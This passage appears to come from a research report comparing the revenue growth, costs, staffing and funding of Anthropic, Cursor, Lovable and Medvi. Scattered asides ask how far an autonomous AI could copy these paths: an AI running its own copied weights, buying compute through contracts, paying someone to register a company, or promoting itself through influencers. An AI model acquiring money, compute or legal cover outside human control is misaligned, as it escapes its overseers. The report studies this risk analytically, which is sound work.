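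Most of these promises are not debts yet, because the suppliers haven't delivered the capacity. How much Anthropic is free to spend therefore depends on how many of the future payments are counted. Its September cash and investments would cover the next 12 months' payments with about $62 billion left over, but would fall hundreds of billions of dollars short of covering all the payments it couldn't get out of.

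Anthropic expects to pay for computing capacity from future sales, but by September customers had committed to buy only $13.8 billion of service that it had yet to deliver. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it.

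For an AI that wants money mainly to buy computing power, however, such contracts may be more useful than cash. Anthropic could sign them because suppliers expected a registered company with billions in revenue and willing investors to pay its bills for many years. Money in a cryptocurrency wallet would not have secured that much capacity.

### Investors, partners and customers

Investors put $124 million into Anthropic in May 2021, the year it was founded and well before its first sales. By February 2026 they had provided $30 billion in a single round.

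Outside firms also help sell Claude and set it up for customers, so counting only Anthropic's own employees would understate how many people its growth required. The consulting firm PwC builds Claude into projects for its clients, and the data company Snowflake sells it jointly with Anthropic under a $200 million partnership. Google sells Claude too, and it also invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it.

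Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to a Reuters report relayed by 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* ("Anthropic's prospectus tells all"). Some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which would fit the importance of coding agents.

The business has since become less dependent on its largest buyers. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%, falling to 21% in the third quarter. Losing one of them would hurt Anthropic much less than losing the British government would have hurt Innova. Anthropic can also lose business when it starts competing with its customers. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product.

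Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue over the nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. EconoTimes notes that this is not a forecast of how much revenue Anthropic will lose by enforcing its rules. The estimate covers only the customers Anthropic identified, and may include money they spent on permitted uses. Even so, a small part of the fastest growth on record came from customers a stricter seller might have turned away.

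## Cursor: record sales with costs above revenue

Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded Anysphere in 2022. It makes Cursor, a code editor with AI models built in, and most people call the company Cursor too. Cursor grew from $1 million to $100 million of ARR in about 12 months and reached a run rate of $1 billion in November 2025, when its product still cost more to deliver than customers paid for it.

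In the table below, the figures up to April 2025 come from Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, and the June figure from Dotan's *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (2025). The Information reported the $1 billion and $2.7 billion figures. The $2 billion figure comes from Çelebi's *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles* (2026), and the $4 billion figure is an estimate from Sacra's *Cursor*.

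| Date | Run rate |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million |
| By February 2025 | $100 million |
| April 2025 | $200 million |
| June 2025 | $500 million |
| November 2025 | $1 billion |
| By early March 2026 | $2 billion |
| March or April 2026 | $2.7 billion |
| May 2026 | $4 billion |

Cursor's growth barely slowed as it got bigger. Its revenue run rate doubled about every 2.7 months between February and November 2025, and about every three months from then until May 2026. By contrast, OpenAI's doubling time had risen to about seven months by the time its revenue reached a few billion dollars a year.

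The estimate for May is the least certain figure. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that Reuters reported only $2.6 billion in June, but that covers business customers only. Sacra attributes about 60% of Cursor's revenue to large corporate buyers, which would put the total at about $4.3 billion, so the two reports are compatible.

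If revenue grew steadily between the dates in the table, Cursor had delivered only about $1.5 billion worth of service in total by May 2026.

### What shortened the path

Cursor's founders built it from the code of VS Code, Microsoft's editor. Microsoft publishes most of that code under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. The founders therefore started with a finished editor that many programmers already knew how to use, and could spend their time on the AI features. For example, Cursor predicts a programmer's next edits, including edits in other files. Programmers can also ask for a change in plain English and review the result before accepting it.

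The founders did not have to train a model either. Cursor sent its users' requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and paid for each request. It could therefore sell a product built on other companies' years of work about a year after it was founded. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026) dates the launch to March 2023 and reports that the founders reached their first $1 million in recurring revenue within 12 months.

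Demand for such a tool already existed. Microsoft's GitHub introduced an AI assistant called Copilot in 2021, and Asplund puts Copilot's ARR at $400 million in November 2024. Cursor only had to persuade programmers that its product was better.

Programmers can try Cursor on a free plan that includes 2,000 code completions a month. The Pro plan costs $20 a month, which a programmer can pay by card without asking an employer. Those who liked it told colleagues, and whole teams then moved to a business plan at $40 per person. Cursor had more than 40,000 customers in 2024. By April 2026, 67% of Fortune 500 companies used it, according to Fortune (2026), though a single team is enough for a company to count as a user.

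When Cursor sold to whole companies, it faced some of the same obstacles as Wiz. Sacra notes that many large companies block new programming tools for security reasons and stay with GitHub, which they have already vetted. Cursor added features for these buyers, such as a log of what its users and agents do. But by then it had hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and it had supporters inside many of the companies it wanted to sell to.

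### Staff and salespeople

In August 2025, Cursor had about 150 employees and a run rate above $500 million, or more than $3 million of annualised revenue per employee. Wiz had about $200,000 per employee when it passed $100 million of ARR. Cursor presumably had fewer than 150 employees when it reached $100 million, about six months before August 2025. By April 2026 it had more than 300, so its staff had roughly doubled since August while its run rate had grown about fivefold.

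The company hired slowly, and once turned down a candidate for a management job after a month-long trial in which the person met almost everyone on the staff. Many of the people it hired had started as users who tested features, reported bugs and talked to each other in Cursor's online community, according to Fortune (2026). This gave the company applicants who already knew the product, and a good deal of free testing.

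Cursor began to build a large sales organisation only after most of its percentage growth had happened. In February 2026 it hired Brian McCarthy, a former president of the data-security company Rubrik, to run sales worldwide. Its run rate was by then near or above $2 billion. It probably had some salespeople before McCarthy arrived, since corporate buyers provided about 60% of its revenue by early March.

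### How a subscription can lose money

A customer on the Pro plan pays the same $20 a month however much they use it, but Cursor has to pay for every request it sends to a supplier. Suppose a typical request contains 20,000 tokens of code and produces a 1,000-token answer, and the supplier charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The request then costs Cursor 7.5 cents. A subscriber who makes 100 requests a month costs Cursor $7.50, and one who makes 2,000 costs it $150. Cursor breaks even at about 267 requests a month.

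The table shows what happens if 12 out of every 100 subscribers are heavy users. The prices and numbers of requests are invented.

| | 88 light users | 12 heavy users | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $1,760 | $240 | $2,000 |
| Payments to the supplier | $660 | $1,800 | $2,460 |
| Left over | $1,100 | −$1,560 | −$460 |

The gross margin is −$460 ÷ $2,000, or −23%, even though Cursor makes money on seven out of eight subscribers. Another 100 subscribers with the same habits would double the loss. Zoom, by contrast, had a gross margin of 81% before the pandemic, so each new paying customer normally helped it cover its other costs.

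Cursor's real position in 2025 was similar. Dotan reports that the company's overall gross margin was negative, and that the biggest losses came from a minority of individual programmers who used their subscriptions very heavily. Large corporate customers were more profitable for Cursor because they paid partly based on usage.

In June 2025 Cursor tried to charge heavy users more by introducing the Ultra plan, which costs $200 a month. If the heavy user in the example moved to that plan, Cursor would gain $50 instead of losing $130. But Ultra offers 20 times as much usage as Pro for ten times the price, so someone who used the full allowance could still cost Cursor more than they paid.

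### From minus 23% to slightly above zero

The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026 and turned positive only recently. If the run rate averaged about $1.2 billion over that quarter, Cursor took in $300 million, spent about $370 million delivering the service, and so lost about $70 million before paying for research, marketing or rent.

According to Sacra, Cursor had a slightly positive margin by April 2026 because it sent more of the work to Composer, a model it had trained itself, and sent other requests to cheaper models when they were good enough. Cursor still lost money on individual programmers, but it made enough from large companies to cover the loss.

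According to The Information, Cursor is one of the start-ups that count part of their spending on running models as marketing, which makes both of its margins look better. In the example above, moving $500 of the $2,460 to marketing would raise the gross margin from −23% to 2% without changing the company's total loss. Some companies count the cost of free users' requests as marketing because a free plan is a kind of advertisement. A small positive gross margin is therefore poor evidence that Cursor had stopped losing money on its users as a whole.

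Raising prices risked losing customers. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, reported in July that higher prices were driving business customers to Anthropic's Claude Code. Other companies were leaving both products for open-source tools that cut their AI coding bills by as much as 97%.

### Investors paid for the losses

Cursor raised about $3.4 billion in four rounds over 15 months, according to Sacra. OpenAI had also invested at an earlier stage.

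| Date | Amount raised | Value placed on the company |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $60 million | $400 million |
| December 2024 | $105 million | $2.5 billion |
| June 2025 | $900 million | $9.9 billion |
| November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion |

Cursor used little of this money at first. In August 2025 it had about $1 billion in cash, nearly as much as it had raised, and a source told Dotan that its monthly cash use was in single digits, presumably millions of dollars. Spending then rose sharply. The November round should have brought its cash to about $3.3 billion, but it had only $2.7 billion at the end of January 2026, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, which Nordqvist cites. That implies Cursor used about $600 million in less than six months.

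Losses on subscriptions explain only part of the drop. Cursor was also training its own models and hiring, and in December it agreed to buy Graphite, which makes code review tools. Some of the November money may have gone to existing shareholders who sold their shares, in which case the company never had it to spend.

At the end of January, Cursor had about $2.15 billion in cash beyond the $550 million it owed. Investors had supplied more than that, so Cursor's sales had added nothing overall to the resources it retained, even though it had probably delivered about $700 million worth of service by then.

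A seller without investors could not have sustained such losses for long. At a gross margin of −23%, a seller with $1 million in savings could provide only about $4.3 million worth of service before the money ran out, even with no staff to pay. Cursor's growth therefore partly reflects how much its investors were willing to spend. An AI with no backers would have to charge more or limit usage, which would probably slow its growth. But an AI that ran its own copied weights would pay only for rented machines, while Cursor had to pay what its suppliers charged.

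### Suppliers that also competed

Anthropic released Claude Code around the time Cursor passed $100 million of ARR. A few months later, Dotan described Anthropic as both the supplier Cursor depended on most and its fiercest competitor. When Cursor resold a Claude model, it paid Anthropic a price that included Anthropic's profit. Anthropic could sell the same model through Claude Code and pay only for the computing.

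If Cursor was one of Anthropic's two big unnamed customers, as some investors guessed, it paid Anthropic about $550 million in 2025. Its own sales that year were about the same, roughly $530 million based on the run rates above.

Cursor's other suppliers were not much safer to rely on. OpenAI had once tried to buy the company and had its own coding agent, Codex, which reached a run rate of $1 billion in January 2026. Google invested in Cursor's November 2025 round, but it had already paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a rival editor, and hire some of its staff.

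Having several suppliers gave Cursor some bargaining power. In August 2025, Truell praised GPT-5 in OpenAI's launch broadcast, and Cursor offered the model to its users the same day. Dotan thought GPT-5 might free Cursor from its dependence on Anthropic.

Asplund writes that Claude Code's run rate overtook Cursor's in late 2025, helped by the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Programmers were also starting to hand whole tasks to an agent, which made the editor less important. Cursor declared a state of emergency and put its effort into training its own model, but it lacked the computing power to do so on the scale it wanted.

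### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had plenty of computing power because it had merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. On 21 April, SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership to train models, with SpaceX supplying machines and Cursor supplying staff, data and code. The deal also gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. If SpaceX didn't buy it, SpaceX would pay Cursor $10 billion, which SpaceX described as payment for the joint work, according to Neowin's *Elon Musk's SpaceX aims for AI dominance* (2026). Fortune (2026), reporting on SpaceX's prospectus, calls it a termination fee. The $10 billion was several times Cursor's total sales up to then.

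Cursor had been negotiating to raise at least $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, but did not announce that round before the sale. SpaceX used its right to buy Cursor on 16 June, a few days after its own shares began trading. Truell wrote on X that he was "excited to be joining forces with SpaceX to build useful AI", as The National (2026) reports. SpaceX had already said in its prospectus that programming gives quick feedback on the quality of a model's work, and that programmers' daily use of Cursor could provide valuable training data.

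The sale closed on 14 August. SpaceX paid with about 391 million of its shares, roughly 3% of the company, and used cash only for fractional shares. It also replaced Cursor employees' unvested shares and options with its own. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, puts each of the four founders' stakes in Cursor at 4.5%, which was worth about $2.7 billion at the agreed price.

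The price was about 40 times the value of all the service that Cursor had delivered by May. Selling the company made its owners far richer than its revenue to that point could have, because the buyer paid for revenue it expected in the future. This is another way a business's owners can gain more than its revenue. It would be hard for an AI to do the same, because SpaceX was buying a team of engineers and corporate customers as well as software, and the sellers needed legal title to their shares.

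Cursor probably accounts for only a small part of the growth in SpaceX's AI revenue. That revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists the purchase of Cursor among the causes. But SpaceX owned Cursor for only 48 days of the third quarter. At an annual run rate of $4 billion, Cursor would have added about $530 million in that time, or a tenth of the increase. Renting computing power to other AI companies mattered much more. Anthropic alone, which was Cursor's main supplier and competitor, had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

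### OpenAI's notice

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The reasons it gave concerned two businesses that now belong to SpaceX. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

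OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about 11 weeks, but decided to withhold its next model, Astra, from the start. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

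Cursor responded that OpenAI's models were a tiny part of its business, according to The Information. Cursor had a financial interest in playing down the loss, but it had alternatives. It had released Grok 4.5, a model made with SpaceX's AI division, in July, and Grok 4.6 followed two days before the sale closed. The software developer Reece (2026) explains in *More on Cursor* that programmers with their own OpenAI account could still connect it to Cursor and pay OpenAI for each request. Only those who got OpenAI's models through a Cursor subscription would lose them.

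Huxiu reported that OpenAI had reversed the decision by early November, so the cut-off apparently never took effect. A similar notice from Anthropic in the summer of 2025 would have been far more dangerous for Cursor, because it then had no comparable model of its own and its customers could have switched to Claude Code.

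## Lovable: growth by word of mouth and a developer community

Lovable sells a web service that builds apps for people who can't write code. A user describes an app, such as a customer portal with logins and file uploads, in ordinary language, and Lovable generates a working version in the browser. The company announced $100 million of ARR in July 2025, which was eight months after its relaunch by the most favorable count. It had reached $30 million before hiring any salespeople.

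### GPT Engineer and two weak launches

Anton Osika released GPT Engineer, the program that became Lovable, in June 2023, while he was chief technology officer of another start-up. Users ran it from a command line, and it wrote code from a short description. It was open source, so anyone could read, copy and change it for free. According to Sacra's *Lovable*, within two months it had 40,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Starring a project is free and works like bookmarking it.

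Osika and a former colleague, Fabian Hedin, founded a company that November to turn the program into a product for people who couldn't code. Poyar, who writes a newsletter about how start-ups grow, reports that their first web version attracted little notice in December 2023. They released a better one in August 2024, but its growth soon flattened.

In *An Initially Failed PH Launch Turned Around* (2024), Osika reports that the launch on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products, got more than 500,000 views, 16,000 sign-ups and 850 paying users. At $20 a month, the starting price after the relaunch, 850 subscribers would have paid about $204,000 a year. A very popular open-source project had therefore produced very little revenue after 17 months.

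The relaunch as Lovable on 21 November 2024 went much better. ARR passed $1 million in eight days, according to Sacra's *Lovable vs Bolt.new vs Cursor*. By then the developers had found a way to stop the AI from getting stuck and made it more reliable on large projects. Stephane and Sebastian (2025), who worked at Lovable, write in *Lovable's two Failed Launches and What we got wrong about PLG* that users had seen GPT Engineer as a "fun tool". They also credit a connection to the database service Supabase, which let people build complete products with logins instead of prototypes. The product, name and marketing all changed within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

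### From free use to a company contract

Lovable relied on product-led growth, as Zoom did. The process has five steps.

1. Someone tries the product for free. Lovable has a free plan, and sometimes gives away more. On 8 March 2026 it was free for everyone, and people built or updated more than 500,000 projects, according to Founded, a business site that shares an investor with Lovable.
2. The user quickly gets something to show. One Lovable employee made a tool that turns a LinkedIn profile into a personal website almost instantly, and people used it to create 20,000 sites.
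3. The user shares the result. Lovable runs a showcase where users vote for each other's apps. Each app has an "Edit with Lovable" button, which shows visitors how its maker built it and lets them create a similar one.
4. Some users pay. The Pro plan costs $25 a month and includes 100 credits, which users spend on building and running apps. An app that attracts visitors can therefore keep bringing in money after its maker has finished it.
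5. Use spreads at work. Stripe's *Lovable on using pricing as a growth engine in the AI market* explains that Lovable used to charge for each person but now lets any number of colleagues share a workspace and its credits. Inviting a colleague costs nothing until that person starts building.

About 5% of the people who signed up during the Product Hunt launch paid. *Eight months in, Swedish unicorn Lovable crosses the $100M ARR milestone* gives 2.3 million active users and at least 180,000 paying subscribers in July 2025, so about 8% of active users paid. Those subscribers paid an average of at most $46 a month.

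Osika said that by November 2025, about half of Lovable's customers had large-company accounts (Nolan, 2025, *Lovable's CEO targets enterprise customers*). Most of these accounts began with one employee, and a few grew into contracts worth millions of dollars. Hedin said in September 2026 that two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies used Lovable (Constantin, 2026, *Now you can have an agent navigate it*). Some of these companies came to Lovable after finding that their staff had already built thousands of apps.

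A company in that position still has reasons to vet Lovable. Hedin accepts that security teams are right to worry about so much new code, and Lovable itself had a serious fault that, for about ten weeks, potentially let any logged-in user with the link to a public project read the project's source code and chat history. But, as with Cursor, these buyers already have employees who rely on the product.

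### What the founder's following added

Osika advises founders with small audiences to message two or three people with larger ones and ask them to spread the word. He credits this and a single tweet with bringing GPT Engineer to 52,000 GitHub stars. During the Product Hunt launch, he found that a shortened post on Twitter reached over 20 times as many people.

After the relaunch he posted constantly about new features and users' successes, and Lovable's engineers posted about their own work too. Lenny Distilled quotes Elena Verna, Lovable's head of growth, as saying that influencers' videos also worked from the beginning. Lovable used little conventional advertising at first. GrowthTalent reports that the company bought subway and billboard ads only after passing $300 million in ARR.

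Osika's following helped people hear about the product, but it didn't make them pay for it. He already had most of his GitHub stars before the two weak launches. According to The AI Corner's *How Lovable hit $400M ARR in 14 months with 146 people*, he later called it "a bad idea" to try to keep the open-source community going alongside Lovable.

The growth of a rival, Bolt, suggests that the timing mattered more. Bolt also builds apps from plain-language descriptions. It came out in 2024 and had $40 million of ARR by March 2025, according to Stanoev (2025), in *Lovable*. Lovable had about $30 million that month. Bolt's maker, StackBlitz, also had an audience, from an earlier product with two million users. But the two companies had different founders and followers and still grew at a similar speed in the same few months, so demand for this kind of product was probably rising very fast.

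In *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, Verna (2026) also gives much of the credit to the market. She previously ran growth at Dropbox, SurveyMonkey and Amplitude, none of which grew like Lovable, and says methods that had failed for her before worked at Lovable. Her account is somewhat more credible because it plays down her own contribution. However, Lovable has hundreds of competitors in the same market, and most have grown far less.

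An AI could easily write posts and contact influencers, but it would start without Osika's followers, and publicity would make people curious about who ran the business.

### The arithmetic of spread

Two numbers determine how fast a product spreads by word of mouth, according to For Entrepreneurs, a website for company founders. The viral coefficient, K, is the average number of new users that each user brings in. The cycle time is how long it takes a user to bring them in. If each user shows an app to ten people and 6% of them sign up, K is 0.6.

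Suppose that a product starts with U0 users and each user recruits others only once, in the cycle after joining. The first group brings in U0 × K people, who bring in U0 × K², and so on. If K is below 1, each group is smaller than the last, and the total approaches

U0 × (1 + K + K² + …) = U0 / (1 − K)

With K = 0.6, 1,000 initial users bring in 600 more by word of mouth, who bring in 360, who bring in 216, and so on until the total levels off at 2,500, or 2.5 times the initial group.

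If K is above 1, each group is larger than the last. After n cycles the total is U0 × (K^(n+1) − 1) / (K − 1). With K = 1.2, the same 1,000 users become about 32,000 after 10 cycles, 225,000 after 20 and 1.4 million after 30.

This growth can't continue forever, because users increasingly talk to people who have already joined. If a fraction x of the possible audience has joined, K falls from 1.2 to about 1.2 × (1 − x). K drops below 1 once more than a sixth of the audience has joined, and after that each cycle adds fewer people than the one before.

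Cycle time can matter as much as K. At K = 1.2, the number of new users per cycle doubles every 3.8 cycles. That takes 11 days if a cycle lasts three days, but nearly four months if it lasts a month. Lovable's cycle could be very short because users have something to share on the day they sign up.

Few companies publish K, and some of the best measurements come from old advertising campaigns. A campaign for Tide Coldwater detergent had a K of 0.041. It began with more than 900,000 people and reached about 40,000 more through sharing. A charity campaign by the television company Oxygen Network after Hurricane Katrina had a K of 0.769, the highest that the researchers who measured it had seen. Its 7,064 initial participants brought in another 23,544, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

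Because even 0.769 is below 1, *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016) advises big companies to reach a large initial audience with ordinary advertising and treat any sharing as a bonus, rather than rely on sharing alone. A useful app might spread better than a forwarded advertisement, so these values are only a rough guide to Lovable's.

Lovable's fast growth doesn't prove that its K was above 1, because new users also kept arriving from outside. If K is 0.6 and posts, press coverage and influencers bring in 10,000 people every cycle, the product eventually gains 25,000 users per cycle, and more if the outside attention grows. A newcomer whose K is above 1 could start growing rapidly from a handful of early users, but one whose K is below 1 has to keep finding new audiences.

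### Staff, costs and investors

Lovable needed far fewer people than Wiz to reach the same ARR.

| Date | ARR | Employees | ARR per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $30 million | 18 | $1.7 million |
| July 2025 | $100 million | 45 | $2.2 million |
| March 2026 | $400 million | 146 | $2.7 million |

About ten of the first 18 employees wrote code, and three worked on growth.

Lovable also needed little capital at first. It told Poyar that it had used up only $2 million to reach $30 million of ARR. By then it had raised about $22.5 million, so most of that was unspent. It closed a $200 million round a week before announcing $100 million of ARR, too late to have paid for much of that growth. Lovable's early growth, unlike Cursor's or OpenAI's, might have been possible with a few million dollars.

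Lovable raised another $330 million in December 2025, and Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026) reports its latest round, $400 million in August. It has raised about $950 million in total. If ARR grew steadily between the reported milestones, Lovable had delivered a little over $400 million worth of service by September 2026, less than half of what it had raised.

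Lovable's gross margin was 36% in May 2025, which leaves $9 of a $25 subscription to pay for staff and everything else. The company pays OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the models behind its product, and at first it lost a lot of money on its most active users, as Cursor did. It then changed its usage limits so that it would make at least a small profit even on users who used their full allowance. It aimed for a 65% margin in the second half of 2026.

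Verna argues in *Growth lessons behind Lovable's $6.6B valuation* that free credits are a marketing investment, so the 36% may leave out the cost of serving free users.

### Customers who leave

Lovable calculates ARR by multiplying the previous month's revenue by 12, so the figure is a run rate. A customer who needs only one website has a reason to cancel once it is built.

In September 2025, dev.ua's *Is the Vibe coding hype over?* reported Barclays data showing that traffic to Lovable had fallen by 40%. Osika responded with a chart of growth in paying users. According to Agent Pulse, critics pointed out that the chart showed only the net change, so it could hide many cancellations. Still, ARR doubled between July and November, so the fall in traffic was a poor predictor of sales.

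The available figures on retention come from Lovable and are hard to interpret. Stanoev gives a rate above 85% in March 2025 but doesn't say over what period it was measured. If 85% of customers stay each year, 15 out of 100 leave within a year, compared with about 86 if 85% stay each month.

Lovable also reported in November 2025 that total spending by its existing customers was rising despite cancellations. This too is compatible with many customers leaving. If half of 100 customers paying $25 a month leave and the rest increase their spending to $51 each, total spending rises by 2%. Verna says that Lovable keeps a similar share of its paying customers to Dropbox and Amplitude, according to TeamDay's *Lovable's $200M ARR*.

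### The slowdown

Lovable's growth has slowed a great deal, despite speeding up for a few months. Asplund's *Lovable at $84M ARR growing 36% MoM* gives the annual recurring revenue (ARR) for June 2025, and the March figure is implied by the growth rates it reports. The later figures come from Lovable's announcements and Sacra's estimates.

| Period | ARR at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
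| January to March 2025 | $7 million to about $33 million | 1.3 months |
| April to June 2025 | About $33 million to $84 million | 2.3 months |
| July to November 2025 | $100 million to $200 million | 4 months |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | $200 million to $400 million | 3 months |
| February to May 2026 | $400 million to $500 million | 9 months |
| May to September 2026 | $500 million to $600 million | 15 months |

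The last two doubling times are approximate because the milestones are round numbers and their dates are uncertain. But the dollars added each month have also fallen. Lovable added $100 million of ARR in February 2026 and about $25 million a month between May and September. On 19 November, Verna still put ARR at "over $600 million".

If Lovable's ARR had kept doubling every 2.3 months after July 2025, it would have reached about $7 billion by September 2026. A forecast based on the company's first few months would therefore have been more than ten times too high.

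Usage seems to have stalled as well. Lovable reported more than 200,000 new projects a day in March 2026, or about 1.4 million a week. PoweredbyAI's *Lovable says it has hit $500M in annualized revenue* (2026) gives one million a week in June, and Verna gives 1.2 million in November. If Lovable counted projects the same way each time, people were starting fewer in November than in March.

One likely cause is competition from ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Muse, which can now build simple websites and apps for people who already use them for other things. The companies that make ChatGPT and Claude also supply models to Lovable. Lovable may also have already reached many of the people who were easiest to persuade.

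In March 2026, Lovable's revenue chief said ARR could pass $1 billion by the end of the year, according to Briefly's *AI vibe coding darling Lovable is racing toward $1 billion in revenue*. To reach $1 billion from about $600 million in mid-November, Lovable would have to grow as fast as it did in the spring of 2025, when it was less than a sixth of the size.

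## Medvi: large sales with almost no staff

Medvi, an American website that sells weight-loss drugs, had $401 million in sales in 2025 and two full-time employees, its founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot. The New York Times profiled it in April 2026 as an example of what a tiny team can build with AI. But Medvi paid other companies to do most of the work behind each sale, and regulators, journalists and customers have accused it of misleading advertising.

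Medvi mostly sells GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite by imitating a natural hormone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, has approved the best-known brands, such as Wegovy and Zepbound. Medvi mainly offers compounded versions, which pharmacies prepare themselves and the FDA has not approved. The injections cost $179 for the first month and $299 for each refill, according to GlobeNewswire's *MEDVi GLP-1 Weight Loss Claims Evaluated* (2026), a promotional release. Medvi listed Ozempic, a brand-name version, at $1,999 a month.

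### How reliable the sales figures are

The $401 million covers Medvi's first full year, according to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026). The New York Times said it had verified Medvi's revenue and profits using the company's financial records (Buntz 2026, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*). That makes the figure more reliable than most start-ups' ARR announcements, but less reliable than audited accounts. Some readers of the newspaper's profile doubted the figure. A search-engine specialist thought Medvi's web traffic was far too low for such sales, and an accountant recommended an audit.

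The number of customers allows a rough check of the sales figure. Medvi reported 250,000 customers by the end of 2025, which works out to about $1,600 in sales per customer. At Medvi's prices, that would pay for the first month and almost five refills, which is plausible for a drug that people take for months. But Medvi's website has given very different numbers, with over 100,000 patients in March 2026 and more than 500,000 in April. If Medvi had only 100,000 customers in 2025, they would have spent an average of about $4,000 each, which is more than the price of a full year of injections (less than $3,500).

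The other famous figure, $1.8 billion, is a forecast of Medvi's 2026 sales, not a price that anyone had offered for the company. To meet it, Medvi would have had to sell an average of $150 million a month, four and a half times its 2025 average, in a year when it was taking down many of its advertisements.

Even without the forecast, Medvi grew about as fast as the record-holding software companies. MEDVi, LLC was registered on 4 April 2024. Its 2025 sales of $401 million average just over $33 million a month, so at least one month must have reached that level. This means Medvi's annual run rate reached $400 million within 21 months of registration. Lovable took 15 months from its relaunch to reach $400 million of ARR, or 32 months from the release of its first code.

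However, Medvi keeps a smaller share of its sales than most software companies do, because much of what patients pay goes toward the doctor's assessment and the drug.

### What AI did and what other companies did

Gallagher told the Times that he built the company with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, along with Midjourney and Runway, which generate images and video. Medvi's website carries a notice that AI may have produced its text and pictures. Contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies also worked for the company, so even the parts that Medvi ran itself needed more than two people.

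According to EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026), Medvi handles marketing and the online customer experience, while other companies provide the medical care, prescriptions, drugs and deliveries. Two firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop, supplied doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance as a package. Medvi's terms state that it is not licensed to practise medicine.

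OpenLoop provided nearly everything a newcomer would need. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes an OpenLoop guide that offered prospective partners suggested page layouts, marketing plans, and access to prescribers, pharmacies and payment handling. OpenLoop's chief executive says the company serves more than 100 organisations across all 50 states.

The number of people this took is not public, but the amount of work allows a rough estimate. If all 250,000 customers bought injections at the listed prices, $401 million would pay for 250,000 first orders and about 1.2 million refills. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each new patient and pharmacy staff spent ten minutes preparing and shipping each order, the clinicians would have worked about 42,000 hours and the pharmacy staff about 240,000. At 1,800 hours a year, that is roughly 160 full-time workers, not counting advertising or customer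 support.

The ten-minute figures are guesses, and halving or doubling them gives about 80 or 310 workers. Still, counting 160 workers would lower Medvi's sales from $200 million per employee to about $2.5 million per person, which is close to Lovable's revenue per employee. Lovable also depends on people at other companies, so the comparison shows only how much the two-employee figure leaves out.

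### Whose names and licences Medvi used

Darby Day of North Carolina sued OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx in November 2025 over weight-loss tablets he had bought through Medvi. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) identifies who held many of the registrations involved in the sale.

| Task | Who did it | Registration, licence or guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Selling to patients | Medvi | MEDVi, LLC, a company registered in Delaware |
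| Buying advertising from The Offer, a marketing firm | Medvi | Gallagher personally guaranteed payment |
| Deciding whether to prescribe | Licensed clinicians | OpenLoop Healthcare Partners, P.C., a medical company registered in at least 43 states |
| Preparing and shipping the tablets | Triad Rx | Triad Rx, Inc., which says it has licences in over 45 states |

The medical company's officers include Dale Lensing, the father of OpenLoop's chief executive, Jon Lensing. Jon Lensing's name also appears in official filings for a company that shares Triad Rx's address and dispensed Day's tablets. Day argues that OpenLoop controls the pharmacy.

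Medvi could therefore start selling prescription drugs without spending years obtaining medical and pharmacy licences. According to the complaint, there was also no public information about Medvi's owner or managers, only the address of its registered agent, which accepts legal papers for it. But business partners could still require a real person to be liable. The Offer's contract made Gallagher, as sole owner, responsible for Medvi's debts, and a judge later allowed The Offer to pursue his personal assets. An AI might pay someone to register a company, but it would be harder to find someone willing to guarantee the company's debts.

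### Growing without investors

Medvi needed little capital because others had already paid for expensive parts of the business. OpenLoop had its own investors (Axios, 2026), and the pharmacies already had premises and staff.

The way Medvi bought advertising also helped. Under a contract signed in September 2024, an affiliate marketer called The Offer earned a fee only when someone it sent to Medvi became a customer. The Offer therefore took the risk of paying for ads that brought in no customers.

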